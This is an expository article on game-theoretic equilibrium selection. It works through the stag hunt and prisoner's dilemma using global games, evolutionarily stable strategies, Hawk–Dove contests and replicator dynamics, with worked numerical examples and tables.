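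There may be no fully satisfactory rule. Van Damme describes a 1996 result by Henk Norde and colleagues about consistency, the requirement that if some players are committed to their part of a solution, the solution for the others should stay the same. Any equilibrium of a game can be part of the only equilibrium of some larger game. The two hunters would hunt stag in the only equilibrium of one such game and hare in that of another. A consistent rule must therefore allow both equilibria when the two hunters play alone, so it cannot single one out.

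### How slight uncertainty about payoffs selects an equilibrium

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derived risk dominance instead of assuming it. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range, and each player observes them with a small error. Rational players then rule out strategies one after another until only the risk-dominant action is left.

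Suppose a stag is worth 5 to each of two hunters and a lone stag hunter gets nothing, as before. A hare is worth h whatever the partner does, and h depends on how many hares there are in the forest. The hunters initially consider every value from −2 to 7 equally likely. A negative value means that catching a hare isn't worth the effort. Each hunter then looks around and estimates h. Their errors are independent and equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5. If the hunters knew h exactly, mutual stag and mutual hare would both be strict equilibria for any h between 0 and 5.

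The argument starts with a hunter whose estimate is above 5. She hunts hare even if her partner is certain to cooperate, because a hare is worth more to her on average than a share of a stag.

If a hunter's estimate is 4.5, her partner's could be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.5. There is a 12.5% chance that it is above 5, in which case the partner will certainly hunt hare. Stag therefore succeeds with probability at most 87.5% and is worth at most 4.375, so she hunts hare too. The same calculation rules out stag for every estimate above about 4.46.

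Her partner can work this out too. Once both know that anyone with an estimate above 4.46 will hunt hare, hunting stag becomes too risky for anyone with an estimate above 4.07. Repeating the step lowers the boundary to 3.77, then 3.54, and so on.

The same reasoning works upward from the lowest estimates. A hunter whose estimate is below 0 hunts stag whatever she expects her partner to do. A hunter whose estimate is slightly above 0 then has a good chance of being paired with someone who hunts stag, so she hunts stag too. Repeating this step raises the boundary below which everyone hunts stag to 0.54, then 0.93, 1.23 and 1.46.

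Both boundaries converge on 2.5. A hunter whose estimate is exactly at a boundary thinks her partner's estimate is equally likely to be above or below it. If everyone above hunts hare and everyone below hunts stag, her partner is equally likely to hunt either, so hunting stag is worth 2.5 to her on average. As long as the upper boundary is above 2.5, a hunter there strictly prefers hare, as do hunters with slightly lower estimates, so the boundary keeps falling. The lower boundary rises by the same reasoning. Hunters who estimate a hare's value at 3 therefore hunt hare, and those who estimate it at 2 hunt stag, which is the risk-dominant choice in each case.

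With smaller errors, the argument takes more steps but reaches the same conclusion. Suppose the largest possible error is 0.01 and both hunters estimate 3. Each is sure that stag would be better for both, and that her partner knows this. But her partner's estimate might be 3.02, and a partner with that estimate would have to allow for the first hunter's being 3.04. After about a hundred steps, the chain reaches an estimate above 5, at which hunting hare is the only sensible choice. Nearly perfect information is thus very different from common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

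Carlsson and van Damme prove that this happens generally in two-player, two-action games as the errors vanish. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact distribution of the payoffs or the errors. But the possible payoffs must include cases in which one action is dominant and cases in which the other is, even if the hunters are certain that they are not in any of those cases. If everyone knew that a hare could never be worth less than nothing, the upward chain would have no starting point, and always hunting hare would be an equilibrium even when hares were worth only 1.

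It also matters that both hunters are estimating the same thing. Harsanyi's purification argument preserved all three equilibria by using small private variations in taste that were independent between players. Van Damme and Carlsson give a hunting version in which each hunter independently has a small chance of meeting an especially tempting hare. With the running example's payoffs and a 10% chance, a hunter who sees no such hare can expect her partner to hunt stag 90% of the time. Stag is then worth 4.5 to her and an ordinary hare 3, so they can keep hunting stag. The appropriate version depends on whether the hunters are uncertain about the whole forest or about what each of them happens to meet.

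The chain of reasoning requires a lot of foresight from the hunters, and van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau credited his with much less. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, show that a simple rule leads to the same choice. With many players, each can estimate the payoffs, assume that every possible share of cooperators is equally likely, and choose the best reply. With two players, this means assuming that the partner is as likely to cooperate as not.

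Risk dominance and global games can favour different equilibria when there are more than two players. Suppose three hunters must all cooperate to catch a stag, and each share is still worth 5. By van Damme and Carlsson's formulas, Harsanyi and Selten's general definition of risk dominance favours stag if a hare is worth less than about 1.91, while the global game leads to stag only if a hare is worth less than 5/3, or about 1.67. The two approaches make different assumptions about how the other hunters' choices are related, which doesn't matter when there is only one other hunter.

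In the global game with two hunters, both hunt hare whenever a hare is worth between 2.5 and 5, although both would be better off hunting stag. Talking might remove this loss. Morris and Shin report an analysis by Sandeep Baliga and Stephen Morris in which the players can tell each other their estimates before choosing. If a player who takes the safe action doesn't benefit from her partner taking the risky one, so that T is no larger than P, there is an equilibrium in which both report honestly and reach the efficient outcome. If T is larger than P, each player wants to talk the other into the risky action even when she plans to play safe, so fully honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium. Partly informative messages may still leave both players better off than saying nothing.

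## Which strategies can withstand a few mutants?

Animals don't reason through a hundred steps about each other's estimates, as the hunters in a global game may have to. Yet in many species rivals settle disputes without using their most dangerous weapons. Biologists had often explained this restraint as good for the species. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed an explanation in which natural selection acts only on individuals. They looked for what they called an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which persists once everyone has it because any mutants who behave differently leave fewer offspring.

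Each player in this theory inherits a strategy rather than choosing one, meets partners at random, and leaves more offspring the higher its payoff. Maynard Smith (1974) notes in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* that this removes a difficulty in applying game theory to people, which is that money, injury and death are hard to put on one scale. For animals, every outcome can be measured by its effect on the number of offspring. Taylor and Jonker (1978) point out in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* that the same mathematics applies to people who tend to switch to whichever strategy is doing well.

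### The definition and two equivalent tests

Let u(p, q) be the average payoff to a player who cooperates with probability p when the partner cooperates with probability q. Suppose everyone in a large population uses p, except for a small share ε of mutants who use y. Anyone's next partner is a mutant with probability ε, so the incumbents lead the mutants by

(1 − ε)[u(p, p) − u(y, p)] + ε[u(p, y) − u(y, y)]

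The first bracket compares how the two types do against incumbents, and the second how they do against mutants. When ε is tiny, the second bracket matters only if the first is zero. The strategy p is therefore an ESS if two conditions hold for every other strategy y:

1. u(p, p) ≥ u(y, p), so a mutant does no better against an incumbent than another incumbent does.
2. If those two payoffs are equal, u(p, y) > u(y, y), so an incumbent does better against a mutant than another mutant does.

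The first condition requires p to be a best reply to itself, so every ESS is a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. If such an equilibrium is strict, every mutant does worse against incumbents than incumbents do, so the strategy is an ESS without needing the second condition.

There are two other ways to define the same strategies. One uses an invasion barrier, a share of mutants below which the incumbents always do better than the mutants. The barrier is uniform if a single number works for every kind of mutant. The other is local superiority, meaning u(p, x) > u(x, x) for every strategy x close to p but different from it.

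These agree because a population's average payoff lies between the incumbents' payoff and the mutants'. A population of incumbents with a few mutants cooperates, on average, with some probability x close to p, and its average payoff is u(x, x). The incumbents therefore earn more than the mutants exactly when they earn more than this average, which is local superiority. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979) proved the equivalence in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, and used it to show that an ESS attracts nearby populations in a standard model of selection. Their proof allows a different barrier for each mutant, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem with a uniform one. The two versions are equivalent in games with finitely many actions, because the barriers of an ESS can't get arbitrarily close to zero.

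### Testing each equilibrium

Against a partner who cooperates with probability x, cooperating gains xa − (1 − x)b over defecting. A player who cooperates with probability p instead of x gets a fraction p − x of that gain, so

u(p, x) − u(x, x) = (p − x)[xa − (1 − x)b]

An equilibrium p is an ESS if this is positive for every x close to p.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is p = 0. With the example payoffs, the formula gives x(1 + x), which is positive for every x above zero, so defection is the game's only ESS.

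In the stag hunt, there are three equilibria to test:

- **All stag (p = 1).** The formula gives (1 − x)(5x − 3), which is positive for x between 0.6 and 1, so this is an ESS.
- **All hare (p = 0).** The formula gives x(3 − 5x), which is positive for x between 0 and 0.6, so this is an ESS too.
- **The mixture (p = 0.6).** The formula gives −5(x − 0.6)², which is negative for every x other than 0.6, so this is not an ESS.

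In general, the stag hunt's mixture passes the first condition with a tie, since stag and hare pay the same against it. The second condition then decides. Against a mutant who hunts stag with probability y, the incumbent's advantage is

−(a + b)(y − x*)²

Both margins are positive, so an incumbent always earns less against a mutant than a second mutant of the same kind would. Incumbents hunt stag with probability 0.6. Against a mutant who always hunts stag, an incumbent gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 on average, while two such mutants get 5 each. Against a mutant who always hunts hare, an incumbent gets 1.2 on average, while two such mutants get 3 each. Both kinds of mutant can therefore invade.

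This is true whether every hunter mixes or 60% always hunt stag and 40% always hunt hare. Taylor and Jonker note that with only two actions, the ESS test agrees with their test of whether a disturbed population returns to equilibrium. With three actions, the two tests can disagree. In one of their examples, a group of mutants has a higher average payoff than the incumbents, so the equilibrium is not an ESS. But the group contains two types, and one does much better than the other, so the mix of mutants changes and the population spirals back to the equilibrium.

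The weak equilibria that appear when a margin is zero also cannot withstand a few mutants. All-hare has an advantage of −2x² when the payoffs are (5, 3, 3, 3), and all-cooperate has an advantage of −(1 − x)² when they are (3, 0, 3, 1).

### How large an invasion can each equilibrium resist?

Suppose a share ε of a stag-hunting population switches to hare. Stag now yields an average payoff of 5(1 − ε) and hare yields 3, so the stag hunters do better as long as ε is below 0.4. If a share ε of a hare-hunting population switches to stag, stag yields 5ε and hare still yields 3, so the hare hunters do better as long as ε is below 0.6. In general, the barrier is 1 − x* for all-stag and x* for all-hare.

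Mutants who mix are easier to resist. Those who hunt hare half the time disturb the stag hunters half as much as those who always hunt hare, so the barrier against them is 0.8 instead of 0.4. Those who hunt hare less than 40% of the time do worse than the stag hunters however common they become. The barriers of 0.4 and 0.6 hold against the most disruptive mutants, so they are uniform.

The risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger barrier, since x* is above 1/2 exactly when hare is risk dominant. If a hare is worth 2 instead of 3, the barriers swap and all-stag can resist up to 60% mutants.

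An ESS requires only that the barrier be above zero. If each hunter's share of a stag were worth 3.01 instead of 5, all-stag would still be an ESS, but its barrier would be about 0.3%. A single hare hunter in a population of 100 would exceed that, which is one reason small populations need a separate analysis.

Defecting dominates in the prisoner's dilemma, so defectors can resist any share of cooperators, even though cooperators raise the population's average payoff. If 10% of a population of defectors switches to cooperating, the average rises from 1 to 1.29, but cooperators get 0.3 while defectors get 1.4, so cooperation dies out. Selection favors the strategy that does better within the population, so an ESS can be bad for everyone.

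Maynard Smith found the same thing in contests won by the more persistent animal. At the ESS, the two contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth, although the group would do best if contestants gave up after a short random time.

### Why the mixture in Hawk–Dove is stable

In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals compete for something of value V. Two doves share it, a hawk takes it all from a dove, and two hawks fight until one is injured, which lowers its payoff by C, where C > V. With V = 4 and C = 10, and dove counted as cooperating, the payoffs are (R, S, T, P) = (2, 0, 4, −3), so a = −2 and b = −3. These are the stag hunt's margins with their signs reversed, and x* = (−3)/(−5) is again 0.6.

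A population in which every animal plays dove with probability 0.6 can resist any share of mutants. Mutants and mixing animals get the same average payoff against a mixing animal, but mixing animals do better against a mutant. If the mutant plays dove with probability y, their advantage is 5(y − 0.6)², which is positive unless y = 0.6. For example, against a mutant that always plays hawk, a mixing animal gets −1.2 on average, while another such mutant gets −3. Against a mutant that always plays dove, a mixing animal gets 2.8 on average, while another such mutant gets 2.

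| Game | What everyone does | ESS? | Mutants resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defects | Yes | Any share |
| Stag hunt | Hunts stag | Yes | Up to 40% |
| Stag hunt | Hunts hare | Yes | Up to 60% |
| Stag hunt | Hunts stag with probability 0.6 | No | None |
| Hawk–Dove | Plays dove with probability 0.6 | Yes | Any share |

In an appendix to Maynard Smith's paper, John Haigh proved that a symmetric game with two actions always has an ESS unless a player's own action never affects its payoff. A game with three actions may have no ESS. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time, and a mutant who always plays rock earns the same average payoff as the equilibrium strategy against either opponent. Maynard Smith reports a computer simulation of another game without an ESS, in which the population kept cycling.

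### When players have different roles

Hawk–Dove also has two asymmetric pure equilibria, in which one animal plays hawk and the other plays dove. With these payoffs, the hawk gets 4 and would get 2 by switching, while the dove gets 0 and would get −3, so both equilibria are strict. Miękisz lists both, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy incorrectly states that the game has no equilibria in pure strategies. Neither equilibrium can be an ESS if the animals are interchangeable, because two animals with the same pure strategy always do the same thing.

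The mixture is no longer an ESS if the animals can see a difference between them, such as which arrived first, because a mutant could then play hawk as the owner of a territory and dove as an intruder. Suppose each animal is the owner in half of its contests and ownership doesn't affect the payoffs. Against the mixing incumbents, the mutant averages 1.2, just as they do. But when two mutants meet, the owner gets 4 and the intruder gets 0, for an average of 2, while an incumbent who meets mutants averages 0.8.

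The mutant's rule is an ESS, and so is the opposite rule, under which owners give way to intruders. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, find that a visible difference typically produces two such ESSs even if it doesn't affect the animals' strength or what they stand to gain. Maynard Smith cites an experiment by Hans Kummer with hamadryas baboons. A male that had watched another male bond with a female did not challenge him for her. When Kummer reversed the males' roles and introduced a different female, the first arrival again kept her.

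In *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (1980, reprinted in 1988), Reinhard Selten proved that an ESS must be a pure strategy if two opponents always have different roles. Geritz (2011) gives a short proof in *Evolution and the Theory of Games* that the ESSs are exactly the strict equilibria when both players know their roles.

If an equilibrium is not strict, a player in some role, say an intruder, could act differently and do just as well against the incumbents. A mutant who makes only this change ties with the incumbents when it meets one of them, so the equilibrium is an ESS only if it meets the second condition, that incumbents do strictly better than mutants against a mutant. But an intruding mutant always faces an owner, and mutant owners act exactly like incumbent owners. The new behaviour therefore never meets itself, so the mutant ties again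 and the equilibrium isn't an ESS.

Roles make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting in both roles remains the only ESS. If each hunter in the stag hunt can see which of them is older, the only ESSs are still to hunt stag in both roles and to hunt hare in both, because a rule that assigned stag to one role and hare to the other would mismatch every pair.

A shared signal can create new ESSs. If both hunters can see the weather, hunting stag on sunny days and hare on rainy days is also an ESS, since a mutant who breaks the rule loses 2 on a sunny day or 3 on a rainy one. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that when roles don't affect payoffs, the possible patterns of play at an ESS are exactly the strict and symmetric correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, players act on signals that may be related.

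### Weaker definitions for games with roles

Selten's result rules out all mixtures in a game with distinct roles, and some theorists have looked for definitions of stability that would allow them. In *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compare these definitions, treating each role as a separate population with its own mutants. A definition that requires the incumbents to beat the mutants in both roles still excludes every mixture, and so does one that compares total payoffs across the two roles.

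A weaker test requires the incumbents to do better than the mutants in at least one role. A mixture can pass this test, but only if mutants always appear in both roles at once, because mutants in only one role would tie with the incumbents.

The stag hunt's mixture fails even this test, for the same reason it fails So and Ma's. If mutants in both roles hunt stag slightly more often, both gain. The Hawk–Dove mixture also fails, because owners who play hawk slightly more often and intruders who play dove slightly more often both gain when they meet. The matching pennies mixture passes because no joint change can help both players.

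### What the test leaves out

The barriers apply to one invasion at a time. If a quarter of a stag-hunting population switches to hare, the switchers do worse and their share starts to shrink. But if another quarter of the population switches before that happens, half of it hunts hare, the payoff from hunting stag is only 2.5, and the stag hunters do worse than the hare hunters. Whether invasions are likely to overlap depends on how often mutants appear and how quickly selection removes them, neither of which is part of the definition of an ESS.

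The test also can't show which of two ESSs will evolve. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that animals should display harmlessly and escalate only if their opponent does. Later, J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves found another ESS in the same model, a mixture of hawks and "bullies", who escalate but retreat if the opponent fights back. According to Maynard Smith and Parker, which one evolves depends on how the species' ancestors behaved. They compare this to how ostriches, antelopes and kangaroos evolved different ways of moving quickly over open plains. All-stag and all-hare are also both ESSs, so a population can remain at either one.

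A strategy is an ESS only relative to a given set of possible mutants. All-hare resists anyone who hunts stag with a fixed probability, but it can be invaded by mutants who recognise each other by a new signal that doesn't reduce their payoffs. These mutants hunt stag together and hunt hare with everyone else. They get 3 from the incumbents, the same as the incumbents get, and 5 from each other, so they spread. Robson called such a signal a "secret handshake" in 1990. It can also let cooperators invade a population of defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, since they get 3 from each other and 1 from everyone else. But a later mutant who gives the signal and then defects gets 5 from them, so cooperation collapses. In the stag hunt, a mutant who gives the signal and then hunts hare gets only 3 when the others get 5, so it doesn't spread.

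## Where does a population settle under replicator dynamics?

The ESS test compares payoffs just after a small invasion. It doesn't show how quickly the invaders disappear, or where a population will go if it starts far from any equilibrium. Both questions require a rule for how each strategy's share of the population changes over time. The best-known rule is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker proposed in 1978 and Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund later named. Under this rule, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average.

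### Two ways to derive the equation

Taylor and Jonker started from reproduction. Suppose each individual always cooperates or always defects, offspring behave like their parents, and payoffs are growth rates. When a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators average f_C = xR + (1 − x)S and defectors average f_D = xT + (1 − x)P. The whole population averages f = x f_C + (1 − x) f_D. The number of cooperators then grows at the rate f_C and the total population at the rate f, so the cooperators' share grows at the difference:

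dx/dt = x(f_C − f)

In a population of 600 cooperators and 400 defectors with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cooperators average 1.8, defectors 3.4 and the whole population 2.44. The cooperators are multiplying, but more slowly than the population as a whole, so their share falls at a rate of 0.6 × (2.44 − 1.8) = 0.384.

Since f is a weighted average of the two payoffs, f_C − f equals (1 − x)(f_C − f_D). The last bracket is the familiar advantage of cooperating, xa − (1 − x)b, which gives

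dx/dt = x(1 − x)[ax − b(1 − x)]

Only the margins a and b appear in the replicator equation, so changes to the payoffs that leave the margins unchanged have no effect on the shares. Neither does a death rate that is the same for everyone. If every payoff doubles, the population follows the same path twice as fast.

Imitation leads to the same equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that Karl Schlag analysed in 1998. Each player compares their payoff from the last round with that of a randomly chosen player. If the other player earned more, the first copies that player's action with a probability proportional to the difference. Comparisons between a cooperator and a defector occur at a rate proportional to x(1 − x). Either one may have earned more, depending on whom each happened to meet, but the average net flow toward cooperation per comparison is proportional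 to f_C − f_D.

The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when almost everyone takes the same action. It is zero when everyone does, because neither inheritance nor imitation can introduce an action that nobody is using.

### The prisoner's dilemma: every mixed population moves to defection

With a = −2 and b = 1, the equation becomes

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x)

This is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so cooperation declines from any mixed starting point. The equation has an exact solution, in which x/√(1 − x²) shrinks in proportion to e^(−t). If 1% of the population defects at the start, the defectors' share reaches 10% after about 1.2 units of time, 50% after 2.5 and 99% after 6.6. One unit is the time in which a payoff of 1 would multiply a population by e (about 2.7). The cooperators' share approaches zero but never reaches it.

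The right-hand side is also zero at x = 1, so all-cooperate is a rest point, a state that doesn't change if left alone. It is not a Nash equilibrium, since any player would gain by defecting. The population stays there only because it has no defectors to copy.

### The stag hunt: two basins with a boundary at 0.6

With a = 2 and b = 3, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5x − 3)

The rest points are 0, 0.6 and 1. Between 0 and 0.6 the last bracket is negative, so the population moves to all-hare. Between 0.6 and 1 it is positive, so the population moves to all-stag. These two ranges are the basins of attraction. A population starting at exactly 0.6 stays there.

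When there are two actions and neither margin is zero, only four patterns are possible, one for each combination of signs. The table shows them as phase lines, with arrows marking the direction of movement.

| Sign of a | Sign of b | Phase line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | + | 0 ← ← ← 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| + | + | 0 ← ← x* → → 1 | Stag hunt |
| − | − | 0 → → x* ← ← 1 | Hawk–Dove |
| + | − | 0 → → → 1 | Games in which cooperating dominates |

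*A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (Chen, Yi and Ma, 2026) gives the same four patterns for two actions and 49 for three. Nobody has a full classification for more than three actions.

Linearising the equation shows how fast a population leaves or returns to a rest point. Near a rest point, the curve of dx/dt against x is almost a straight line. If its slope there is λ, a small disturbance changes in proportion to e^(λt), so it dies out if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. The slope is −b at x = 0, −a at x = 1 and ab/(a + b) at x*.

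| Game | Rest point | Slope | Small disturbances | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | All defect (0) | −1 | Die out | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | All cooperate (1) | +2 | Grow | No |
| Stag hunt | All hare (0) | −3 | Die out | Yes |
| Stag hunt | Mixture (0.6) | +1.2 | Grow | Yes |
| Stag hunt | All stag (1) | −2 | Die out | Yes |

A small group of stag hunters among hare hunters halves about every 0.23 units of time, while a small group of hare hunters among stag hunters halves about every 0.35. The slopes at the all-hare and all-stag equilibria have sizes 3 and 2, the same ratio as their basins, 0.6 and 0.4. The risk-dominant equilibrium, all-hare, therefore attracts more starting points and recovers faster from small disturbances.

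Near the mixture, a disturbance doubles about every 0.58 time units. A population that starts at 61% stag takes about 4.7 time units to reach 99% stag. One that starts at 60.1%, ten times closer to the mixture, takes only 1.9 time units longer. So a population can stay near the mixture for a while, but only if it starts extremely close.

A zero slope doesn't determine whether a rest point is stable. When b = 0, as with payoffs (5, 3, 3, 3), the equation is dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x) and the slope at all-hare is zero. A population that starts near all-hare still moves away from it, but slowly at first, taking about 25 units of time to go from 1% stag to 2%. When a = 0, as with payoffs (3, 0, 3, 1), cooperation also declines slowly at first from near 100%.

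### How the static and dynamic tests are related

A group of general theorems, known as the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory, connects rest points with equilibria. To state them, we treat the share of the population playing each strategy as that strategy's probability in a mixed strategy. The population is in a Nash equilibrium if this mixed strategy is a best reply to itself. A rest point is stable if a slightly disturbed population stays close to it, and asymptotically stable if the population also returns to it.

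Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, sets out the theorems in the table and notes that the converses generally fail.

| If a state is … | then it is … | The converse fails for … |
|---|---|---|
| a Nash equilibrium | a rest point | all-cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma |
| a stable rest point | a Nash equilibrium | the stag hunt's mixture |
| the limit of a path on which every action is in use | a Nash equilibrium | all-hare when b = 0 |
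| a strict Nash equilibrium | asymptotically stable | the Hawk–Dove mixture |
| an ESS | asymptotically stable | some mixtures of three actions |

The second and third results have the same short proof. If a state is not an equilibrium, some action would earn more than the population average there and in every state close by. As long as the population stays close, any share of it using that action grows exponentially, so the population can't remain nearby.

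In a two-action game, the ESSs are exactly the asymptotically stable states, because the same expression determines both. A strategy p is an ESS if (p − x)[xa − (1 − x)b] is positive for every other x close to p. The sign of the bracketed term also gives the direction in which the population moves. If the product is positive, the bracketed term has the same sign as p − x, so x rises when it is below p and falls when it is above.

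Taylor and Jonker give a three-action example in which the two tests disagree. Against the three actions in order, the first action earns (2, 1, 5), the second (5, α, 0) and the third (1, 4, 3). For α between −8 and 8.5, the game has an equilibrium that mixes all three actions. This mixture is an ESS only if α is below 0, but it is asymptotically stable if α is below 3. An ESS is also robust to how individuals produce the mixture. Sigmund reports Ross Cressman's theorem that a strategy is an ESS exactly when nearby populations return to it whatever combination of pure and mixed strategies their members use.

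Rock-paper-scissors shows why the theorems distinguish stability from asymptotic stability. Miękisz notes that the product of the three strategies' population shares stays constant over time, so a population disturbed from the equal mixture circles it forever, without drifting away or returning to it. The mixture is therefore stable but not asymptotically stable.

Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that, in games of any size, a strictly dominated action's share of the population tends to zero if every action is present at the start. Weakly dominated actions can survive in some games.

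All of these results assume that change is continuous. When generations are separate, a population can overshoot, and Taylor and Jonker give a game with three actions in which an ESS is unstable for this reason. The stag hunt doesn't have this problem. If offspring numbers are proportional to payoffs, each generation multiplies the ratio of stag hunters to hare hunters by 5x/3. This factor is below 1 when x is below 0.6 and above 1 when x is above 0.6, so the population can't cross that boundary.

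### Selection can lower the average payoff

Selection can lower a population's average payoff, even though the strategies that spread are the ones that do better than average. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff is 1 + 3x − x², where x is the share of cooperators. It falls as cooperation declines, from about 3 when nearly everyone cooperates to about 1 when nearly everyone defects.

In the stag hunt the average payoff is 5x² − 3x + 3. A population that starts at x = 0.5 is in the hare basin, and its average changes as follows:

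| Share hunting stag | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 |
| 0.4 | 2.60 |
| 0.3 | 2.55 |
| 0.2 | 2.60 |
| 0.1 | 2.75 |
| 0 | 3.00 |

The average payoff falls at first because the remaining stag hunters meet each other less often. At x = 0.5, half the population gets 0.5 less than a hare hunter does. At x = 0.3, 30% of the population falls short, but each by 1.5. Below x = 0.3, so few stag hunters remain that their shortfall has less effect on the average, which recovers. If a population starts above x = 0.6, its average payoff rises from the start and continues rising to 5.

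Selection can lower the average payoff because it depends only on how an action affects the individual using it. If slightly more of the population switches to stag, each switcher gains 5x − 3 and other players gain a total of 5x per switcher, for a combined effect of 10x − 3. Between x = 0.3 and x = 0.6, switching to stag lowers the switcher's payoff but raises the population's average, so selection moves away from stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, this conflict exists at every x. Switching to cooperation lowers the switcher's payoff by 1 + x and raises other players' payoffs by a total of 4 − x, which is always more.

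When both partners always receive the same payoff, each switch helps or harms the partner as much as the switcher, so the average payoff rises as long as the population is changing. Biologists use games of this kind, called partnership games, to model selection among variants of a single gene. Sigmund notes that the asymptotically stable states of a partnership game are precisely the strict local peaks of its average payoff.

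If each hunter receives an extra 3 whenever the partner hunts hare, the stag hunt becomes a partnership game with payoffs (5, 3, 3, 6). The extra payment doesn't change the payoff difference between hunting stag and hunting hare, so the population moves exactly as before. But its average payoff is now 5x² − 6x + 6, which is lowest at x = 0.6 and rises along every path away from it. As the population moves from x = 0.5 to all-hare, the average falls at first in the original game but rises throughout in the partnership game. To tell whether a population's members are getting better off, we need to know how their actions affect each other as well as how the population moves.

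### Two populations that play against each other

Suppose now that the hunters come from two villages. Each hunter always pairs up with someone from the other village but copies only people from her own. Let x be the share hunting stag in the first village and y the share in the second. Each village's payoffs depend on what the other one does, so the equations become

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5y − 3)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(5x − 3)

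The possible states form a square whose four corners are rest points, as is the mixture (0.6, 0.6). The corners where both villages hunt hare or both hunt stag are asymptotically stable. At the other two corners, one village hunts stag and the other hare, and any small disturbance grows. In the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding equation is dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + y), and both populations still move to defection from every mixed start.

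Near the mixture, where u = x − 0.6 and v = y − 0.6 are small, du/dt ≈ 1.2v and dv/dt ≈ 1.2u. Adding the equations shows that u + v grows at the rate 1.2, and subtracting them shows that u − v shrinks at the same rate. The mixture's eigenvalues, the two-dimensional counterparts of the slopes above, are therefore +1.2 and −1.2. If both villages drift toward stag, each gives the other more reason to hunt it, and they move further from the mixture. If one drifts up by 0.01 and the other down by 0.01, each pushes the other back toward the mixture. The mixture is therefore a saddle, a rest point that attracts from some directions and repels in others.

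Dubey and colleagues give a general formula for these eigenvalues. When the two villages have the same payoffs, it reduces to plus and minus ab/(a + b). They also show that in a two-population game with two actions each, a mixed equilibrium is either a saddle or a centre, which the populations circle, so it is never asymptotically stable.

This makes the Hawk–Dove mixture unstable, although it is asymptotically stable in a single population. With margins of −2 and −3, the equations near the mixture are du/dt = −1.2v and dv/dt = −1.2u. The eigenvalues are again ±1.2, and the difference u − v grows. If one population becomes slightly more aggressive, the other does better by backing down, which makes aggression even more advantageous for the first. If one population consists of owners and the other of intruders, as in an example in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, they end up following one of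 the two pure rules that are ESSs when roles are visible.

The two equations can also describe a single population in which each hunter has one action for when she is the older partner and another for when she is the younger, as long as the two actions are statistically independent across the population. Sigmund shows that replicator dynamics preserve this independence if it holds at the start.

### The curve between the two basins

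In one population the basins meet at a point. With two villages they meet along a curve, which we can find exactly. Dividing dx/dt by dy/dt and putting everything about x on one side gives

(5x − 3)/[x(1 − x)] dx = (5y − 3)/[y(1 − y)] dy

The left-hand fraction equals −3/x + 2/(1 − x), so it integrates to −3 ln x − 2 ln(1 − x), and the right-hand side has the same form in y. The difference between the two integrals is constant, which means that the ratio

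x³(1 − x)² / [y³(1 − y)²]

never changes as the villages move. In general the exponents are b and a.

At the mixture, x and y are equal and the ratio is 1, so any path that ends there must have a ratio of 1 throughout, which means x³(1 − x)² = y³(1 − y)². One solution is the diagonal, x = y. Villages that start with equal shares stay equal and behave like a single population, moving away from 0.6 whether they start above or below it. But x³(1 − x)² rises until x = 0.6 and then falls, so it takes each value below its peak at two points, one on each side of 0.6. Setting x to one of these points and y to the other gives a second curve, which runs from one mismatched corner to the other through the mixture. Villages on this curve move toward the mixture, and the curve is the boundary between the basins.

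| Stag share in the first village | Share the second village must exceed to reach all-stag |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.854 |
| 0.5 | 0.695 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 |
| 0.8 | 0.374 |
| 0.9 | 0.231 |

Suppose that at the start 0.80 of the first village and 0.38 of the second hunt stag. Hunters in the first village begin to give up stag because the second village's share is below 0.6, while hunters in the second take it up because most of their partners hunt it. The second village reaches 0.6 when the first has fallen only to about 0.65, and from then on both move toward everyone hunting stag. If the second village starts at 0.37 instead, the first drops to 0.6 when the second has risen only to about 0.56, and both end up hunting hare. Each village moves in the same direction at first in both cases, so early movement is a poor predictor of where the two will settle.

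The same shape appears in other coordination games. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) shows that the value of the constant ratio at such a saddle defines two curves that cross only at the equilibrium. Two of their branches lead into the equilibrium and two lead out. *Replicator dynamics with turnover of players* (2013) also identifies the branches leading in as the boundary between the basins. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) proves that a conserved quantity gives the exact basins in every two-action game with two matching strict equilibria, even when the players' payoffs differ. It credits this description to earlier work by Zhang and Hofbauer.

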